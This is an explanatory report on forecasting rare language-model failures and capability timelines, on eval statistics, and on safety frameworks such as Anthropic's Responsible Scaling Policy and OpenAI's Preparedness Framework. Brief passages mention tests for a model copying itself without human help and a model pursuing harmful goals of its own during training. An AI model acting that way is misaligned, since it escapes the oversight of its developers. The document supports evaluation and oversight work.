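Some dangerous behaviours are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. If one query in a million leads to a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing one. Over a million queries from users, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, and popular chatbots receive billions of queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occurred (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Their method starts with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may still get a harmful one 1% of the time. A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for much of the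 risk.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) = A/n^β

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which turns this formula into a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries. In this made-up example, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75:

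| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics involving dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

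Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of forecasts must therefore have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute to calculate but is often extremely small. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled complete answers to 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were correct 75% of the time about whether any request would produce that information more than half the time.

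Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a model seem safe to release. In this study, the main method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The main method's overestimates tended to be larger for longer forecasts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

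Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a forecast can be too high or too low. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. But if the test lacks a rare kind of query that is especially risky, the forecast may be far too low. If one query in a hundred million is this kind, a test with a million queries has a 99% chance of missing it, while ten billion user queries would include about a hundred. No formula fitted to the common queries can correct this error if those queries provide no information about the rare ones.

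Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the users' queries come from the same source. That may be reasonable for ordinary use, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless-looking rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

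The method predicts how an existing model will behave over a larger number of queries. A developer can use this forecast to decide whether a finished model is safe to release to millions of people. But A and β describe one model's answers to one set of queries, and further training can change both. To estimate when a later model will become dangerous, the developer would also have to predict how A and β change from one model to the next, which these experiments did not attempt.

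### Reducing and reporting the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to run each test more times. A confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving its width takes about four times as many attempts. If the first version of Mythos Preview had finished 30 of 100 attempts instead of 3 of 10, the exact interval would have run from 21% to 40%.

For very rare behaviours, evaluators can use sampling methods that make failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a version of a model altered to misbehave more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

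Another approach divides a rare event into several less rare ones. If 10% of queries pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the combined rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator never has to measure a rate below 10%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Its figures apply to artificially generated prompts and don't estimate how often users would see such answers.

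The choice of interval matters too. The textbook method takes the observed success rate q and adds and subtracts 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and ten attempts are not a large sample. When every attempt fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 10 | 95% interval for 3 of 10 |
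|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0% to 28% | 11% to 61% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which uses a better approximation for small samples. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least as often as stated but is usually wider than necessary. The extra width is reasonable when underestimating a danger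 would have serious consequences.

All these intervals assume independent attempts, and related test items break that assumption. Several questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, as do repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose that a model makes m attempts at each task, n in total, and that results on the same task have a correlation of ρ. The attempts are then worth only about

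n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten attempts at each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 18. The 32 steps of a simulated attack don't count as 32 separate results for the same reason, since a model that gets stuck early can't attempt the later steps.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for related questions also makes intervals too narrow in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate. AISI calculates its intervals for task length by repeatedly drawing new samples from its tasks and the attempts at each task. This accounts for related attempts, but it can't produce a kind of failure that never occurred in the data.

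Only six of the tasks in AISI's short tests take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that fails on 39% of long tasks could still have produced this result. Repeating the same six tasks would do little to change that figure, so a better estimate would need a larger set of long tasks.

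## How well have forecasts dated capabilities that carry risk?

Forecasters have often predicted AI test scores a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but they have been wrong by several years about when some abilities that matter for risk would appear. Models reached milestones in hacking and virology sooner than expected, while the measured effect of AI on untrained people's laboratory work was smaller than expected. Irregular scaling only partly explains these errors. In several cases, forecasters didn't know how good existing models were, or the forecasting question measured something slightly different from the ability they cared about.

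### Cyberattacks

AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, such as a website or a compiled program. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed on about 80% of similar tasks that take an expert that long.

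AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit lowers the scores, as in AISI's other tests, and AISI later found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a figure published in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

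An eight-hour horizon is 4.9 doublings above Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. Counting from that model's release, horizons would reach eight hours around the end of 2028 at the November rate, or in late summer 2027 at the February rate. Mythos Preview got its perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks in the spring of 2026. The sample is too small to show exactly how early the model was, but a planner relying on even the faster trend would have been unprepared.

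AISI did not offer either trend as a forecast, and it calls its exponential curve an imperfect model that is neither a prediction nor a law. But a government deciding how soon to strengthen its defences has little other evidence to use, and within five months the available figure changed from 8 months to 4.7 months and then to "unclear".

Later results have not settled whether the trend changed. In May, AISI said it couldn't tell an isolated jump from a new, faster trend, and its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to measure the newest models well. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, made a separate estimate with ten security professionals, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimated doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. This supports the earlier acceleration but doesn't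 test for a second one, because the models The Decoder named were all released before April.

The next major result came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow down. The evidence for rapid progress is strong, but it does not strongly support any particular new rate. Solving one network does not show how long a task a model can complete, and in late November AISI's blog still listed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

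Two OpenAI models also solved the Zero Energy test earlier than expected. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News the test was originally expected to remain unsolved until 2027. AISI had spent five months building it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Some of that surprise may come from the test itself. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and no human defenders were on duty. Models got credit only for obtaining one administrator's password data, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close or got nowhere. Results from three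 models can't show whether the underlying skill rose steadily or jumped, even though the change from no successes to complete success looks like a breakthrough curve.

### A virology milestone and a laboratory trial

The clearest error in dating a milestone comes from biology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They predicted when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median forecast was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, so the median was at least five years too late. Models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance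 on long written questions about creating biological threats.

Poor information is the most likely main cause. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers measured the human teams only after seeing the forecasts. When the forecasters answered, nobody had yet established what score a model would need, so even a perfect forecast of model scores would not have given them the date. The comparison covers only one model, so it can't show whether scores on the test had risen smoothly or suddenly.

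The wrong date mattered because the experts had tied the milestone to a higher risk. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models matched the virologists. Models had already done so, which the experts had not expected until after 2030. By their own estimates, the risk was therefore five times as high as in their main forecast.

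Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, where they overestimated how much language models would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, break the forecasts down by group:

| Group | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
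| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between these two groups. The virologists also greatly overestimated what novices could do with the internet alone, so part of the error had nothing to do with AI. People who do such work every day may forget how hard it is to learn, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of participants with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

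The virology test and the laboratory trial measure different steps between a test score and harm. A model can match specialists at explaining why an experiment failed and still do little for a beginner who can't keep cells alive. The second survey took place after o3 had passed the virology milestone, yet its median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that experts in the first survey had forecast for that case. The second survey used different groups and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But they raise the possibility that experts overstate how much a test result would change their minds when they imagine it in advance.

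### Test scores that rose years early

An early forecasting contest produced one of the largest errors on record. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, had forecasters predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks. On MATH, where the best model then scored 6.9%, they expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, almost reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. On MMLU, they expected 57% by June 2022, but Chinchilla scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of resistance to deliberately distorted images.

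Minerva's scores rose fairly steadily with model size, so its success doesn't look like irregular scaling. Google gave three sizes of its PaLM model extra training on scientific and mathematical text. With one answer per problem, they scored 14%, 28% and 34%. Letting the largest model answer each problem many times and choosing its most common answer raised its score to 50%. The forecasters mainly missed a change in method, which couldn't have been predicted from a curve fitted to earlier models either.

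Later forecasters made similar errors. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 participants, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions of all kinds that had been settled by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

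A more recent example is LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the best score on the collection's hardest level. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results. But a quarter of the superforecasters on the panel expected at least 60% by 2030.

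The median forecast was five years too late on the question as worded, but the score comes from the test's hardest level, which had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The exact 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 15 runs from 12% to 62%. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the forecast concerned the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the panel expected, but the five-year error overstates the difference.

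### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than the scenario described.

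Uplift, or how much AI tools speed up AI research, is an important quantity in the scenario. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. The group's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the scenario was more than half a year ahead of events on this measure. The group says the grading was arguably too harsh because the starting estimate was wrong, and that uplift is still very uncertain.

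This error was in the opposite direction from the one in the virology forecast, but both occurred because people misjudged what existing systems could do and so started their projections from the wrong level.

Forecast dates on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have also moved later. In the months after GPT-4's release in 2023, the median date for the first "weakly general AI" was around 2026. By July 2026, it was August 2028. Forecasters have changed their opinion, but the earlier forecast has not been proven wrong because the event has not yet happened under the question's rules.

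Those rules make the date hard to interpret. One system has to pass a demanding Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous sentences, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Turing test follows the rules of the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held. Forecasters therefore have to predict both when one system could pass all these tests and when someone will put a system through them. The later dates may have little to do with the abilities people associate with "general AI".

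### A steady index with unpredictable parts

Overall progress was much more regular during the same period. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. The best model's score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154 points when it appeared in November 2025. If the trend of 14 to 16 points a year had continued from there, the best score nine and a half months later would have been between 165 and 167. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167.

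That interval includes April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made what AISI calls some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. A government following only the index would have seen nothing unusual. An index can stay on trend while hacking ability accelerates if other abilities improve more slowly or if hacking carries little weight in it. Similarly, average error over many tasks can be predictable even when error on individual tasks is not.

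The comparison does not prove that hacking ability follows an irregular curve. AISI's horizon and Epoch AI's index use different scales, and one point on the index may correspond to a larger change in task length for strong models than for weak ones. Developers may also have put more training into programming and security. Either would produce an apparent break in the cyber trend, even if models trained by a fixed method improved smoothly with compute.

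### Which errors become well known

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The well-known examples support this claim, but they are a selected sample, because forecasts that turn out to be nearly right rarely get written about.

A second bias comes from when errors can be detected. If a forecaster predicts a milestone for 2030 and it arrives in 2025, the error is clear five years before the forecast date. If the milestone is going to arrive after 2030, the forecast can't be proved wrong until that year. Forecasts that were too late will therefore be overrepresented among the long-range forecasts that have already failed.

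The Forecasting Research Institute's biology study asked about 13 possible capabilities. Suppose the forecasters were perfectly calibrated and gave each capability a 5% chance of arriving within a few months. If the 13 were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one arrived in that time and a 14% chance that at least two did. Similar abilities tend to arrive together, which makes two early arrivals even less surprising. The virology result remains a serious error for anyone who relied on the forecast date, but it is weaker evidence about the forecasters' general skill than it seems in isolation.

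A survey that fixes its questions in advance and grades every answer avoids most of this problem. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
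| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, with the largest error on hacking. Epoch AI found two likely reasons for that error in the explanations some participants gave. Some called the benchmark hard without extending its existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Neither reason is that progress was unpredictable, and the second concerns what companies would report rather than what their models could do.

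The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% above it. Of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath is the clearest case of a sudden improvement causing forecasting errors. The improvement came from a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, rather than from a larger version of the old kind.

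Forecasters did worse on questions more closely tied to risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, and the company did so. One such outcome can't show that the forecast was badly calibrated, since events given a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The outcome also depended on the company's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. A developer can be unable to rule this out without having evidence that its model does help novices, so the forecast could be too low even though the laboratory trial that year found no clear benefit.

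Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Outdated information therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than expected, rising 4.8-fold in one year. Revenue helps pay for training compute, so this kind of error affects the first step in any forecast of when a capability will arrive.

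The participants had a better sense of their own uncertainty than these errors suggest. Some gave ranges that they believed had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over seven questions, 77% of the ranges did. The figure was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. But all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so there are at most seven independent tests. The participants were also volunteers, most of whom followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They forecast only one year ahead, but a government usually needs longer to prepare for a new weapon or kind of attack.

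## How do safety rules deal with an unknown date?

Forecasters have been off by several years in predicting when some risky abilities would appear, so most safety rules avoid relying on a predicted date. Developers test models at intervals, or add safeguards once they can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some laws use training compute to decide which models get closer scrutiny. All these rules still depend on assumptions about how abilities grow, and irregular scaling can make those assumptions wrong.

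### A warning before the danger

By the time a test detects a dangerous ability, someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Developers therefore test for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear earlier. For example, completing the opening steps of a cyberattack could be a precursor to completing the whole attack. The distance between the precursor and the dangerous ability is called the safety buffer.

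In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, describe how this plan can succeed or fail. It succeeds if a test detects the precursor early enough for the developer to add safeguards before the dangerous ability appears. It can fail if the gap between the two abilities is smaller than expected, because models can then gain both between one test and the next. There may also be no gap, for instance because a single change in training produces both.

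How often to test depends on how fast abilities grow. If time horizons double every four months, close to METR's 131-day estimate, they grow 2^(6/4) = 2.8-fold in six months. A developer whose best model had a 10-hour horizon at one test could have a model with a 28-hour horizon at the next. Other combinations give these growth factors:

| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
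|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The buffer also has to cover the time it takes to finish the tests and install safeguards. If that takes three months on top of a six-month gap, horizons that double every four months will grow 4.8-fold before the safeguards are ready. The developer has to guess the doubling time, which can change quickly. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking from 8 months to 4.7, expected six-month growth rose from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold.

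More frequent testing doesn't help if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together. That could happen if both depend on knowledge that is equally common in the training text, since Gu and colleagues found that models learned most of a set of equally common facts at nearly the same model size.

A model can also improve without further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and manages its work. It exploited 71% of the flaws when given one attempt at each, and all of them when given several. A buffer measured in training compute would not have covered this improvement, because the training compute had not changed.

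Barnett and Thiergart think testing is more useful against misuse than against a model that acts on harmful goals of its own. A developer can test a finished model and decide not to release it, which prevents misuse as long as nobody steals it. A model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal use, before those tests are complete.

They show that precursor tests can fail, but not how often. The tests can also signal a risk too early. The virology test may be an example, since novices in the laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from language models.

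### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on this approach in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, and committed it to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. It would also test them every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run.

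The tests were meant to raise the alarm when a model reached a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of that level at one test, and Anthropic would increase its effective compute fourfold before the next. A further 1.5-fold increase would then make it dangerous. If effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, Anthropic would have only six to nine weeks to finish the tests and stop training.

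A sixfold increase in compute doesn't always bring the same increase in ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time when the alarm sounds, and that its success rate follows a logistic curve. If the log-odds rise by 3 for every tenfold increase in compute, a sixfold increase raises the success rate to 9%. If they rise by 10, as they might on a breakthrough task, the same increase in compute raises it to 96%.

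The tests could also miss an ability. To look for early signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help, Anthropic listed five example tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half of the tasks would trigger the alarm. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate on all five tasks has about a 23% chance of passing fewer than three, which would not trigger the alarm.

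In October 2024 Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger but now relied on informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before its next full assessment.

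### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also changed the rule for inconclusive tests. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

This kind of precaution makes sense when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose that safeguards cost C whether or not a model is dangerous, and prevent harm worth H if it is. If the probability of danger is p, safeguards are worthwhile when pH > C, or p > C/H. If the harm would be 50 times the cost, they are worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The developer doesn't have to know exactly when a model becomes dangerous, but it needs good evidence to justify leaving the safeguards off.

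OpenAI has taken a similar approach to hacking. Its Preparedness Framework has a High level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level for models that could open new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level need them during development too. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

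OpenAI twice acted before it had settled what the model could do. In February, it applied the High label without waiting for proof. In August, it strengthened its controls more than three weeks before it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began a limited release two days after that designation.

OpenAI's first Critical model came less than seven months after its first High one. If the safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start before any of its models reached High. A precautionary rule can specify when a developer should switch safeguards on, but someone still has to predict when they will be needed so that they are ready in time.

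Anthropic found its preset capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the company remained unsure whether some models had crossed the thresholds. It added the safeguards anyway, but says its uncertainty made it harder to argue for action across the industry.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months on what the company's models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publicly explain how that model changes the analysis. It has 30 days to do the same for a new internal model that poses significant extra risk. The new policy requires Anthropic to argue from the evidence that the risk is acceptable, rather than setting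 a fixed compute interval for testing or a general list of required safeguards for each future level of ability.

Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic therefore promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead first. If every relevant competitor already has strong safety measures, it will wait until it can match them. It makes no such promise if a close rival has weak measures. The date on which safeguards become mandatory therefore depends partly on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

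The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

For automated research, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This threshold is hard to apply. In a later investigation at the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate is too uncertain to confirm or rule out a doubling. It also uses a different baseline, so it can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

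### A low-risk finding and its evidence

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the evidence was not enough to establish it.

Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work for the tests to be very informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, someone who chose it could have meant anything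 from 0% to 50%. If safeguards were worthwhile at any probability above 2%, even 16 answers of "Unlikely" would not justify omitting them.

Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also worried that contacting only these five could bias the result, though it saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured them.

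METR also disagreed about what Anthropic had to rule out. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI systems could speed up progress enormously by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people still chose the research direction. A test for full automation could therefore give warning too late.

METR based its agreement partly on its test results and partly on the months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. That record is useful evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. Waiting for the same kind of evidence about a more capable model would mean accepting the risk in the meantime.

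The review was not fully independent either. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it removed nothing, and METR wants to limit this power in future. Anthropic says that version 3.2 of its policy, in April, allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company's public mission, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

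### A compute threshold in law

Compute thresholds avoid the problem of inconclusive tests, because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times the compute of GPT-3, is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

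Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds based on training compute are likely to fail because compute predicts risk poorly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, which can affect its capabilities. Hooker adds that governments have not justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other threshold.

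The comparison with Falcon slightly overstates the case because it uses parameter counts, and a small model trained on far more text can use more compute than its size suggests. But models trained with equal compute can still differ widely in ability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If those methods become two to six times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model after two years with only 3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would fall below the threshold despite having the same abilities.

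Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the threshold only selects models for scrutiny and tests can then determine the risk. The EU law works roughly this way. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The upper boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated also rises fairly steadily with compute, which supports using compute to decide where to look first. But the Commission can act on an unexpectedly dangerous small model only after someone notices it.

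Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to select a fixed percentile of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. The percentile would keep up with changes in compute, but it would select the same share of models each year regardless of how many were dangerous. An index based on abilities would help, but regulators would need test results, which compute thresholds don't require.

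### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments face a similar choice over when to introduce rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

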